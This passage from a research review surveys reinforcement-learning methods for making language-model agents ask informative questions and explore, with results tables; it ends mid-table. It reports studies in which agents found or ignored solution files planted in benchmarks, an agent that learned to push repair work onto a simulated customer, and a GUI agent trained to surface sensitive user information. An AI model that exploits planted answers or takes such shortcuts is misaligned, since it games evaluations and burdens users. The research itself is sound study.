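training steps, where I₀ is the starting value of I, ε is the threshold for C, and m is the larger of α and β₁ + β₂. Because of the logarithm, starting with a tenth of the informativeness adds a fixed number of steps instead of making the wait ten times longer. So the result describes a delay, and the agent may eventually escape. Without values for the constants, nobody can tell from the theorem whether the delay is ten steps or ten thousand. It also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas common optimisers such as Adam rescale small gradients.

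The theorem doesn't include model size. It applies only inside the region, and a larger model that already uses answers well would start outside it. The theorem therefore can't establish whether self-locking will persist in larger models.

### AReW moves credit within an episode

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, addressed this problem by cutting training episodes short once the agent's beliefs had gone too far wrong, which improved results on five tasks. The new method, AReW (advantage reweighting), keeps the whole episode and labels each question and each belief update as helpful (+1), unhelpful (−1) or neutral (0).

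| Task | A question is helpful if | A belief update is helpful if |
|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation | It involves a trade-off and isn't a repeat | The estimate moves closer to the true preferences |
| MediQ | The patient gives some information and it isn't a repeat | Beliefs move at least as far as they would have after "Unknown" |
| FloDial, a troubleshooting task with yes-or-no questions | The customer replies "Yes" | Confidence in the true fault rises |

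(In MediQ and FloDial, an update after an uninformative reply is helpful if it leaves the agent's belief unchanged.)

These labels are easy to produce, but some are poor measures of information. In FloDial, a "No" is labelled neutral, although it can narrow the possibilities as much as a "Yes". The MediQ label for updates doesn't depend on whether the beliefs moved toward the right answer, so any reaction to the patient scores higher than none.

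AReW then changes the advantage of each step, the number that sets how far training raises or lowers that step's probability:

helpful step: advantage + λ / (number of helpful steps)

unhelpful step: advantage − λ / (number of unhelpful steps)

In an episode with two helpful questions and three unhelpful ones, with λ set to 1, each helpful question gains 0.5 and each unhelpful one loses 0.33. A pointless question in a won game now gets less credit than a good one. The changes always add up to zero, so the agent can't collect extra credit by prolonging the conversation. Using only the sign of each label also avoids the extreme values that made training unstable in ΔBelief-RL.

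AReW's adjustment applies only when an episode contains both helpful and unhelpful steps. If every question in an episode is useless, the question labels have no effect, so the method depends on the agent sometimes asking a good question by chance. AReW leaves the outcome reward unchanged, but it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, so the adjustment could still change which behaviour training ultimately favours.

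### Results on seven datasets

The table compares AReW, using both kinds of label, with PPO using only the outcome reward. "Llama" is Llama-3.1 8B and "Qwen" is Qwen2.5 7B. Scores are out of 100.

| Dataset | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, outcome only | Qwen, AReW | Llama, untrained | Llama, outcome only | Llama, AReW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated preferences, 2 attributes per question | 15.00 | 24.00 | 49.33 | 18.00 | 27.33 | 54.67 |
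| Gated preferences, 3 attributes per question | 10.00 | 18.33 | 80.33 | 12.33 | 11.00 | 77.67 |
| Full preferences, 8 attributes | 2.67 | 30.52 | 47.89 | 3.14 | 55.21 | 61.28 |
| Full preferences, 6 attributes | 4.20 | 32.03 | 44.47 | 5.70 | 6.00 | 54.65 |
| MediQ | 39.00 | 50.50 | 61.25 | 35.25 | 63.50 | 70.75 |
| FloDial, easy | 24.33 | 37.33 | 41.00 | 24.33 | 24.33 | 44.33 |
| FloDial, hard | 13.33 | 21.33 | 42.33 | 17.33 | 31.00 | 49.00 |

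The version published at the ICML 2026 conference keeps the March figures for these seven datasets and adds two customer-service tests, so its abstract refers to nine tasks.

Outcome-only training barely changed or lowered Llama's score on three datasets, but raised it from 3.14 to 55.21 on full preferences with eight attributes. The six-attribute version should be no harder, so the failure there looks more like bad luck in that run than an effect of the task. If so, AReW's main benefit in this case was making success more reliable.

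Labelling only the questions beat outcome-only training on every dataset. Adding labels for belief updates raised the score further in 11 of the 14 comparisons and lowered it in the other three. Training could collapse when λ was too large.

By the team's own measure, the informativeness of Qwen's questions in the gated task with three attributes was 0.05 after outcome-only training and 0.83 after AReW. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because that measure closely matches the labels AReW trained on. When GPT-5 graded the same ability against written criteria, the scores were 0.18 and 0.67. In MediQ, GPT-5 scored the questions only slightly higher with AReW (0.34 versus 0.28) but scored belief updating much higher (0.67 versus 0.36). So in the medical interview, AReW seems to have mainly taught the agent to use answers, and there is only weak evidence that it taught the agent to ask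 better questions.

Zou and colleagues then flipped a random share of Qwen's labels from helpful to unhelpful and back.

| Labels flipped | Gated preferences, 3 attributes | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| Outcome reward only | 18.3 | 21.3 |

AReW stayed ahead of outcome-only training throughout, which the team takes as evidence that the method tolerates noise. But in the preference task, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the score more than flipping 20%. With half of them flipped, the labels carry no information and the team's analysis predicts no benefit, yet the score was still 12 points above the baseline. The most likely explanation is that scores in this task vary by ten points or more between training runs. If so, several of the smaller gains in the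 main results could be partly luck, although the gains of 50 or 60 points are too large for this variation to explain.

The team also added the same labels directly to the reward, as most of the methods in earlier sections would. With accurate labels, this scored 73.67 in the gated task with three attributes, so most of the gain over 18.33 came from having labels for each step. The reweighting mattered more when labels were wrong. With 20% of the labels flipped, the direct reward's score fell to 32.33, while AReW scored 65.00.

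In one of the added customer-service tests, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 agent had its own tools, and a simulated customer could also carry out repairs. When trained with only an outcome reward, the agent came to use its own tools less and have the customer do more of the work. AReW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50. Relying on the customer is a different shortcut from ignoring answers, so this result is better evidence of AReW's usefulness than of self-locking.

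### When training on outcomes does work

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found that outcome rewards can do harm. They used an outcome reward to train three models, which handle both images and text, on visual puzzles. On average, the models were less accurate after training than before. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer backed by evidence, so the reward doesn't train an agent to keep looking.

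Sin and colleagues' results point to a weakness that Zou and colleagues' two abilities do not cover. Before each action, the untrained models had to list the answers they still considered possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the list still had several answers, they answered anyway between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and the puzzles. Sin and colleagues then rewarded the models for continuing until the evidence was sufficient, which cut this rate to between 0.1% and 2.2% and made them more accurate. The trained models' steps revealed about as much information as before, and their lists were not consistently more exact, so much of the improvement came from acting on doubts the models could already express.

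Outcome-only training has worked in other experiments. PAPRIKA's model improved even on a kind of task it hadn't trained on, and outcome rewards raised win rates in the 20 Questions baseline for ΔBelief-RL. PAPRIKA started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 that learned nothing on three of Zou and colleagues' datasets, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

The starting point probably matters most. PAPRIKA's model first imitated thousands of its own wins, and the 20 Questions agents first imitated games won by a much stronger model. Both began reinforcement or preference training with some ability to ask questions and use the answers, which the theorem requires for fast improvement. Zou and colleagues' agents had no such preparation.

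The amount of selection also differed. PAPRIKA picked the quickest successful attempt from 20 or more at each task, which indirectly favours informative questions. In Zou and colleagues' tasks, slow and fast successes received the same reward. They also report self-locking with GRPO, but ran only three attempts per prompt, so many groups of attempts would have contained no success to learn from.

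The tasks also differ in what they require of the agent. MediQ provides four possible answers and a description of the patient, so an agent can improve without using the replies to its questions. 20 Questions provides almost no information at the start. Preference estimation has no equivalent of the patient description, but it requires the agent to turn each reply into changes in a list of decimals, which is hard for a small language model and would make its belief updating weak from the start.

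Finally, the two groups measured different things. Tajwar and colleagues counted successes and turns in PAPRIKA but didn't calculate how informative the questions were. Zou and colleagues' agents also succeeded more often on most datasets after outcome-only training, but a separate measure showed that their questions hadn't improved. Because PAPRIKA's agents took fewer turns and did better on an unfamiliar task, it's unlikely that all of their progress came without better questions, but some of it could have. A direct test would be to train Llama on preference estimation with PAPRIKA's method and measure how informative its questions are as well as its score.

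## Exploring files, tools and software: what agents find and what they ignore, December 2025 to 2026

An agent working with files or software often has no one to ask, so it has to notice on its own when something it wasn't looking for matters. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model tools for listing, reading and writing files, and let it choose its own tasks. The model explored its directory only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. These were informal observations of one small model, but experiments in 2026 found related weaknesses in much larger ones.

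### Solutions left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied environmental curiosity, their term for an agent's tendency to examine and use unexpected but relevant things it finds in its environment. They placed the complete solution to each task in the environment and recorded what the agent did with it.

The team used three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has command-line jobs such as processing data or administering a system, SWE-Bench Verified has real software bugs, and AppWorld has everyday chores in simulated apps for email, notes and calendars. In the first two, the team put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page with the description "returns the complete solution to this task".

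The team counted a discovery when the output of one of the agent's commands showed it the file's name or the new command's description. They counted an interaction when the agent issued a command that referred to the solution, for example to open or run it. Each agent attempted every task ten times. The table shows the percentage of attempts with a discovery and the percentage with an interaction.

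| Model | Terminal-Bench: found → used | SWE-Bench Verified: found → used | AppWorld: found → used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 → 37.1 | 98.2 → 17.4 | 97.5 → 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (355 billion parameters) | 78.6 → 49.9 | 53.4 → 5.9 | 100.0 → 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning (111 billion), fine-tuned on command-line tasks | 79.7 → 50.3 | 93.9 → 14.8 | 90.8 → 6.3 |

The Terminal-Bench figures are the most favorable because the prompt told those agents to investigate every file they discovered before continuing. With a plain prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 23% of attempts.

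A discovery in the first two benchmarks may only mean that the agent saw a file name in a list, and the name "solution.sh" doesn't make clear what the file contains. But a more explicit name didn't make the agent interact with the file more often. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in 8.4% of attempts when it was named SOLUTION.sh, and in 7.0% when the name described it as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first.

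With the solution available, gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench and from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld. The AppWorld gain can't have come from the solution, since the agent called the command that reveals it in only about one attempt in 200. So differences of two or three points between runs are probably noise, which matters for some of the paper's other results.

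### Ignoring the solution, or rejecting it

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents left the file alone because they suspected a trap. Whenever an agent saw a solution but never used it, they had GLM-4.7 read the agent's reasoning in the next three turns. GLM-4.7 found no case in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 itself avoided the solution out of suspicion. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of these attempts contained no mention of the file.

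On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b behaved a little differently, failing to mention the file in 50% of these attempts, mentioning it and moving on in 45%, and explicitly preferring its own approach in 5%. Similarly, in an AppWorld task that required sending a phone message to roommates and friends, the agent listed the available apps, with "solution" between the notes app and a bill-splitting app, then went straight to the phone app's help page. The judge could assess only what the agents wrote, so its results can't rule out that training against cheating made some of them pass over a ready-made answer without giving a reason.

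The agents could use the solution when directed to it. A message sent when gpt-oss-120b discovered the solution, asking it to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, raised its interaction rate on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%. When the task prompt told it to find and run the file, it interacted with the file in 95% of attempts and completed 82% of the tasks. It completed 76% when the prompt contained the solution's text and there was no file.

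Following up a discovery can also hurt performance. In one version of the test, the team encrypted the solution and put decryption instructions in a second file. The agent then completed only 37.9% of the tasks, compared with 44.5% when the environment contained no solution. Most likely, trying to decrypt the solution used up effort the agent needed for the task, in which case the information had negative value for this agent.

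### Tools, reasoning and training data

SWE-agent and Terminus are scaffolds, programs that pass a model's commands to the computer and return the output. Either can give an agent just the command line or add a dedicated file-editing tool. On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues found that adding the editing tool made agents more successful and less likely to use a solution they had discovered.

They saw this even in a version of Command A that they had fine-tuned on bug fixing with only the command line. Giving this model the editor lowered the rate at which it used discovered solutions from about 23% to 20% with Terminus, a relative drop of 13.7%, and from about 12% to 6% with SWE-agent, a relative drop of 48.3%. The fine-tuning had never included the editor, so the team suggests that the habit comes from pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. It could also come from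 other training the model received before the team fine-tuned it.

Adding a tool can make an agent perform better but less curious, contrary to the paper's claim that the most curious configurations also perform best on the unmodified benchmarks. With SWE-agent, gpt-oss-120b solved 5.8% of the original SWE-Bench tasks without the editor and 50.8% with it, but its use of injected solutions fell from 16.0% of attempts to 8.4%. An agent may have less need to explore when it has a reliable way to do the task.

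More computation at test time helped on Terminal-Bench, where the share of discovered solutions that gpt-oss-120b used rose from 18% to 37% to 46% as its reasoning setting went from low to medium to high. On AppWorld, the share stayed near zero at every setting.

Prompts had a smaller effect. With a general instruction to explore first, interaction on Terminal-Bench rose from 23% to 29%, and adding "Be curious" raised it to only 30%. The instruction to investigate every discovered file raised it to 37%. Across the three original benchmarks, the general instruction raised success by an average of 2.6 points, no more than the AppWorld gain that the solution couldn't have caused. So the evidence that it improves ordinary performance is weak, although success rose on all three benchmarks.

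To study the effect of training data, the team compared two versions of Command A on AppWorld. One was trained on successful attempts at AppWorld's own training tasks, and the other on a broader range of command-line tasks.

| Training data | Tasks solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten | Solution used at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 44.2% | 65.8% | 26.9% |
| Broader command-line tasks | 34.5% | 69.0% | 41.5% |

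The narrower training gave better first attempts but less variety across attempts. The team trained each version three times, and every broadly trained model used the solution on more tasks than any narrowly trained one. They conclude that narrow fine-tuning suppresses environmental curiosity. But they report no rates for Command A before fine-tuning, so the broader training may instead have raised curiosity.

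The paper also claims that curiosity doesn't transfer across domains. On SWE-Bench, the version trained on bug fixing used the solution more often than the version trained on command-line tasks (21.5% versus 14.8%). On Terminal-Bench, though, the bug-fixing version came close to the command-line version (47.5% versus 50.3%). This result is about as consistent with some transfer as with none.

Engländer and colleagues tried to train agents to follow up discoveries, using three kinds of examples. Some showed curious first moves, some had files that disappeared and came back midway, and others required the agent to recover from misleading turns. None of the three raised the interaction rate. The training was all supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether rewarding agents for following up discoveries would work.

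### Making a failed attempt worth something

Reinforcement learning on single attempts gives an agent little reason to explore if exploring could make the attempt fail. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* by rewarding an agent for its results across several attempts. Their method, LaMer, is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one.

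The agent gets up to three attempts at a task, all from the same starting point. After a failure, it writes down what went wrong and what to try next, and it can read these notes and the record of earlier attempts when it tries again. Its weights don't change between attempts. In training, each action gets credit for

rewards later in this attempt + γ × (reward of the next attempt) + γ² × (reward of the one after)

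where γ is a number between 0 and 1. An action that loses the first attempt but reveals how to win the second can now earn credit.

Suppose a win is worth 1, and an agent that tries to win immediately has a 30% chance on every attempt. If it spends the first attempt looking around, it loses that attempt but has a 90% chance on each later one. When training is on single attempts, trying immediately is worth 0.3 and looking around is worth 0. Now suppose the agent has up to three attempts and stops at its first win. With γ at 0.6, trying immediately is worth 0.48 and looking around is worth 0.57. With γ at 0.3, trying immediately is worth 0.38 and looking around is worth 0.28. The reward depends only on winning, and γ determines how much exploration is worth.

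The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three tasks. In Sokoban, the agent must push boxes to target squares. In MineSweeper, it must clear a board without hitting hidden mines, and in Webshop, it must find and buy a product that fits a description. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by LaMer and by the best agent trained on single attempts.

| Task | Single-attempt training, first try | Same, within three tries | LaMer, first try | Same, within three tries |
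|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

After three tries, LaMer led by about 12, 19 and 14 points. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On MineSweeper and Webshop it did worse on the first try, so it would be the worse choice for those tasks if the agent had only one chance. We would expect this from the example if LaMer used part of the first try to explore.

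Exploration probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. LaMer also gained 13.5 points from its extra tries on Sokoban, where the board is fully visible and has no hidden layout to discover. Part of what it learned must be how to avoid repeating a mistake. The single-attempt agents also produced less varied attempts, so they had less to gain from trying again. Jiang and colleagues measured this variety, but not how much information each attempt gained.

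LaMer also outperformed the single-attempt agent on harder versions of the same games. Its success rate was about 10 percentage points higher on the Sokoban puzzles with the most boxes and about 5 points higher on the Minesweeper boards with the most mines.

The main test on unfamiliar tasks used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The team trained agents on four kinds of chore and held out two. LaMer succeeded in 81.0% of held-out tasks that required cooling an object and putting it somewhere, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the agent had to find and place two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%. The new chores used the same commands and furniture as the training chores. LaMer also led by 22 points on one of the chores it had trained on, so its leads on the new ones may come as much from being better at household tasks in general as from exploring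 better.

### Rewards for covering new ground

Few experiments have trained agents in web, code or operating-system environments with a curiosity or information-gain bonus. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes research on code agents as limited even for the wider family of rewards that don't require full checking against correct answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) identifies two exploration strategies for agents that operate graphical interfaces: training curricula and specially structured agents. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), uncertainty about an unfamiliar app triggers a search for outside information about it, so "curiosity" there does not refer to a training reward.

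The most informative experiment on rewarding exploration used text worlds. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave agents up to 100 steps to explore without a task, and scored them by

coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints

The checkpoints are places, objects and possible actions that a program extracts from the simulation's internal state. The environments were a simulated science laboratory, a crafting game and ALFWorld.

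Training on task success alone reduced average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 22.2% to 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One agent trained this way stopped exploring a bedroom after a single step. This may reflect habit more than lack of ability, since its training had never rewarded it for acting without a goal.

Ye and colleagues then trained agents with GRPO on a mix of ordinary tasks, where the reward was for success, and free exploration, where it was for coverage. The table gives average success rates across the three environments, both when the agent started a task immediately and when it first explored and wrote notes for itself.

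| Training reward | Qwen2.5 7B, immediate | Qwen2.5 7B, exploring first | Qwen3 4B, immediate | Qwen3 4B, exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Task success only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the agents that had trained on coverage. The mixed training also improved success without an exploration phase, probably because it taught agents to try something else when an action failed. In failed attempts, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%, and agents recovered from 20% of errors, up from zero.

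In ALFWorld, the best balance between the two rewards was five task attempts for every exploration attempt. With that ratio reversed, success fell from 79.5% to 73.2% when the agent explored first.

These experiments don't show that the agents would explore more in an environment they weren't trained in. The closest test modified ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what certain actions required, or adding distracting objects. The agent with mixed training succeeded more often than the one trained only on tasks, but the test didn't measure coverage.

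Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, tested exploration in unfamiliar software. Their agent, JAMEL, clicks and types in web apps, and a step counts as novel if it makes the app run code that hasn't run before. This avoids the noisy TV problem, because a feed that shows random posts runs the same code each time and soon stops counting as novel. For the same reason, the measure misses much of what a user would call information, since opening a second email may run no new code, whatever the email contains.

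Tian and colleagues trained their agent by imitation, without using this signal for reinforcement learning. A general-purpose language model explored 86 apps. The team cut each episode after its last novel step, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the remaining actions. A 2-billion-parameter model compressed each past step into a single vector so the agent could keep its whole history without rereading it.

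On 10 apps absent from training, JAMEL took an average of 20.7 novel steps out of 50. Two other agents of similar size took 8.4 and 5.9, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took 20.9 with screenshots. This is the clearest case of broad exploration in unfamiliar software. But the comparison doesn't include JAMEL's own starting model, or the same model trained on unfiltered episodes. The improvement could therefore come mostly from imitating a capable explorer or from the better memory, with little contribution from the novelty signal.

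Other bonuses are closer to the older curiosity research. *ScreenExplorer* (2025) trained a vision-language model to explore a graphical interface using several exploration rewards, and found that the one based on a world model mattered most. *GUI agent* (2026) used GRPO with a novelty score to train a model to propose requests that lead to new screens containing sensitive user information. Both train exploration as the goal, so more exploration is the expected result and is little evidence of whether an agent would do another job better.

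*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a small experiment that added a novelty bonus to the task reward of a document-search agent. The agent earned an extra 0.1 points when it retrieved a set of passages that no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved. Training without the bonus produced a net gain of four solved problems (five gained, one lost), and training with it produced a smaller net gain. The two runs used different amounts of computation, so this is only weak evidence against the bonus.

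Rewarding variety can fail even when an agent optimises the reward perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example with three states and a reward for spreading visits across states. Every policy that maximises this reward goes to and stays in a state that changes at random and reveals nothing.

### From seeing to using

Seeing more of an environment doesn't reliably lead an agent to use what it has seen. The injected solutions are the plainest evidence, but Ye and colleagues also tested this directly. They had different models explore without a task, gave each model's notes to the same untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent, and measured how its success rate changed.

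| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Notes from thorough exploration helped the agent, while notes from patchy exploration slightly hurt its performance. The better explorers are also stronger models that probably write better notes, so coverage may not explain all of the improvement. Even with notes from an explorer that had found nearly 90% of the checkpoints, the agent succeeded only about 32% of the time, so most of its failures were due to something other than missing information.

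How information reaches an agent seems to matter as much as whether the agent has seen it. Ye and colleagues put the notes into the agent's prompt, and Engländer and colleagues' agents did much better when the solution was in their prompt. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they varied what LaMer could remember between attempts. With only its written reflections, it solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards within three tries, compared with 69.5% when it had only the full record of what it had done and seen. In the reflections, the agent picks out what it needs for the next attempt.

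Rewarding agents for looking isn't enough to teach them this selection. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) examined agents that answer questions about images and can use tools to inspect them. A bonus for successful tool use quickly made the agents rely on tools more, but raising tool use to 100% brought only marginal gains.

LaMer and Ye and colleagues' mixed training did better on tasks because they combined exploration with a reward for eventual success. A reward can also make the link between finding and using explicit. *ToolOmni* (2026) trains an agent to search a large collection of software tools, and its reward for a search includes the product

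(share of the needed tools found) × (share of the retrieved tools selected for use)

An agent earns nothing from this part of the reward if it finds every tool it needs but selects none of them. But calculating this part requires listing the right tools in advance, which is hard to do for unexpected discoveries.

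## From calculating information gain at every turn to training it in, 2025 to July 2026

An agent can calculate expected information gain (EIG) during a real conversation, without any training, because EIG doesn't require anyone to know the right answer in advance, unlike ToolOmni's reward and the belief-change rewards. Systems from 2025 that do this ask much better questions than most of the same language models do on their own, but they need many extra calls to the model before each question. In July 2026, Hartmann and colleagues tried to do this extra computation only during training, by using EIG as a reward.

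### How BED-LLM picks a question

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, built a program that plays 20 Questions using an unmodified language model. The player knows only that the target is an animal, a celebrity or a thing, and has no list of candidates. Each turn has five steps:

1. The model lists about 15 varied hypotheses that fit the answers so far.
2. The program checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer, and drops it if the model gives that answer a probability below 0.2 under the hypothesis. The rest count as equally likely.
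3. The model proposes 15 questions that might split the remaining hypotheses.
4. The model estimates how probable each answer to each question would be under each hypothesis, and the program calculates the EIG from these numbers.
5. The program asks the question with the highest EIG and records the answer. Hypotheses that fit the answer stay on the list for the next turn.

The second step is there because language models propose candidates that contradict earlier answers. After being told that a person was male, GPT-4o-mini still proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. Models also repeat the same names. When the team asked 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted the answers so far, most replies named one of a handful of people, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore asks for a whole list of names at once and ignores the probability the model assigns to each.

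The fourth step uses the second formula for EIG, which subtracts the uncertainty the answer would still have if the target were known. In the paper's illustration, the player knows that a celebrity is male and was born in the 20th century. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is very uncertain (0.89 bits), but it would be almost as uncertain for any particular man on the list (0.88 bits), so the EIG of asking is only 0.01 bits. Asking whether he is European has an EIG of 0.80 bits (0.97 minus 0.17). Earlier methods, including Mazzaccara and colleagues', assumed that each candidate has one definite answer, so they used only the first number in each subtraction.

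The table shows how many of 100 targets the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found, and what happened when the team removed parts of the method.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks questions unaided | 45 | 32 | 32 |
| Model picks from the candidate questions itself | 61 | 39 | 40 |
| EIG, without checking the hypotheses | 46 | 26 | 24 |
| Uncertainty of the answer only | 85 | 59 | 51 |
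| Full BED-LLM | 95 | 84 | 62 |

Across six models and all three sets, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over the unaided model. The check on hypotheses made the biggest difference, because errors in the beliefs used to calculate EIG make the result unreliable. Without the check, the program still chose the question with the highest EIG, but did no better than the unaided model on animals and worse on the other two sets.

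BED-LLM also took longer, needing 2 hours 29 minutes for the 100 animal games, compared with 26 minutes for the unaided model. Its advantage was smaller in a second task, where it asked five multiple-choice questions about someone's taste in films and then recommended ten films. A person's taste in films is harder to state as a hypothesis than the name of an animal.

### Better questions and better shots

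Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested whether more informative questions lead to better decisions. They used a version of the board game Battleship in which a Captain tries to hit four hidden ships on an 8-by-8 grid. The Captain has 40 shots and can ask a Spotter, who sees the whole board, up to 15 yes-or-no questions. Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and three language models played as Captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

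The team's program samples boards that fit what the Captain knows. It translates each proposed question into a short piece of Python code and runs the code on every sampled board to find p, the probability that the true answer is yes. The EIG is then

EIG = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer and ε is the chance that the Spotter gets it wrong. The team set ε to 0.1, which makes a perfect question worth 0.53 bits.

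The program can help by choosing the most informative of up to ten proposed questions, choosing the shot most likely to hit, or deciding whether to ask or shoot. The targeting score below runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of ship squares the Captain hit with the share of shots that hit.

| What the program chooses | Llama-4-Scout: EIG, score | GPT-4o: EIG, score | GPT-5: EIG, score |
|---|---|---|---|
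| Nothing | 0.242, 0.367 | 0.296, 0.450 | 0.470, 0.716 |
| Questions | 0.469, 0.393 | 0.476, 0.471 | 0.499, 0.698 |
| Shots | 0.266, 0.685 | 0.348, 0.727 | 0.474, 0.708 |
| Questions and shots | 0.479, 0.741 | 0.501, 0.753 | 0.499, 0.722 |
| Questions, shots and when to ask | 0.490, 0.764 | 0.513, 0.782 | not tested |

People averaged 0.351 bits per question and a targeting score of 0.615. Llama's questions were worse than people's until the program chose among them, which raised their expected information gain by 0.227 bits, the largest increase in the study. (The abstract reports this increase alongside a figure of 94.2% of the maximum, but Llama's 0.469 bits is 88% of the maximum.) The share of Llama's questions that gained nothing fell from 18.5% to 0.2%. GPT-5 had little room to improve and gained only 0.029 bits.

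Better questions alone barely improved the weaker models' play. A simple program that asked no questions and always fired at the likeliest square given its earlier hits and misses scored 0.614. This matched the human players and easily beat Llama and GPT-4o, which each asked 14 or 15 questions per game. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping track of the possible boards. Better questions raised Llama's score by 0.026 when Llama chose the shots and by 0.056 when the program did. That fits Zou and colleagues' argument that poor use of answers hides the value of good questions, but GPT-4o's gains were nearly the same either way (0.021 and 0.026).

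With the full method, Llama beat GPT-5 in 67% of comparisons on matching boards, and people in 82%. Counting only the Captain's model calls, the method cost $1.44 for 54 games, compared with $1.20 for Llama alone and $143.83 for GPT-5 alone. It is cheap partly because ordinary code does most of the calculation, using a board generator that the team could write by hand. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks have no such generator.

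The team also tried Guess Who?, in which the player gets eight questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. Choosing better questions raised Llama's success rate from 30% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 73%. When the program also chose the final guess, the rates rose to 72% and 90%. Each version played only 60 games, so the gains from better questions alone could be partly luck.

BED-LLM scores only the next question. An earlier method, from January 2025, looks several questions ahead by searching a tree of possible questions and answers. Chopra and Shah (2025), in *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations*, score each yes-or-no split by

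entropy of the split / (1 + |share yes − share no| / 0.4)

An even split scores 1, while a one-against-three split scores 0.36 instead of the usual 0.81. The method also favours questions that helped solve similar cases in the past. In medical diagnosis and troubleshooting, its success rate was about 12% higher than that of an earlier tree search, Uncertainty of Thoughts, and it used about a tenth as many model calls for planning. It saves calls partly by reusing one tree for a whole set of cases. This suits repetitive work, such as one of the medical test sets, which had 104 patients but only five diseases.

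### Turning the calculation into a reward

Hartmann and colleagues named their method ASIG, for Amortised Sequential Information Gathering. "Amortised" means that the model does the computationally intensive work during training, so it can ask good questions directly afterwards. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 20 Questions, using 1,000 targets in 20 categories. A 72-billion-parameter model answered the questions.

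For each question, the model in training supplies up to 15 hypotheses, and the code checks them as BED-LLM does. Let qₙ be the probability of a "yes" if hypothesis n is the target, and let q̄ be the average of these probabilities over all N hypotheses. With only two possible answers, the estimate is

EIG ≈ h(q̄) − (1/N) Σ h(qₙ)

where h is again the entropy of a yes-or-no answer.

From each of many points in a game, the model plays eight short continuations, and a multi-turn version of GRPO compares their rewards. The EIG reward covers only the first question of a continuation, while the outcome reward covers three turns. For the outcome reward, each turn earns 5 points for naming the target and −1 otherwise, with later turns counting slightly less. The code divides the total by 2.71 to keep its size comparable with the EIG reward. Finding the target is worth 1.85 on the first turn, 1.29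 on the second and 0.79 on the third, and missing it on all three gives −1.

In early experiments, the models rarely named a specific target. Hartmann and colleagues therefore used the outcome reward alone for the first 20 epochs (rounds of training on fresh games) and added the EIG reward for the last 20.

The table shows the percentage of targets found within 20 questions, for 100 animals and 100 plants. Neither category was in the training data. Each figure is an average over five rounds of the test.

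| Model | Category | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
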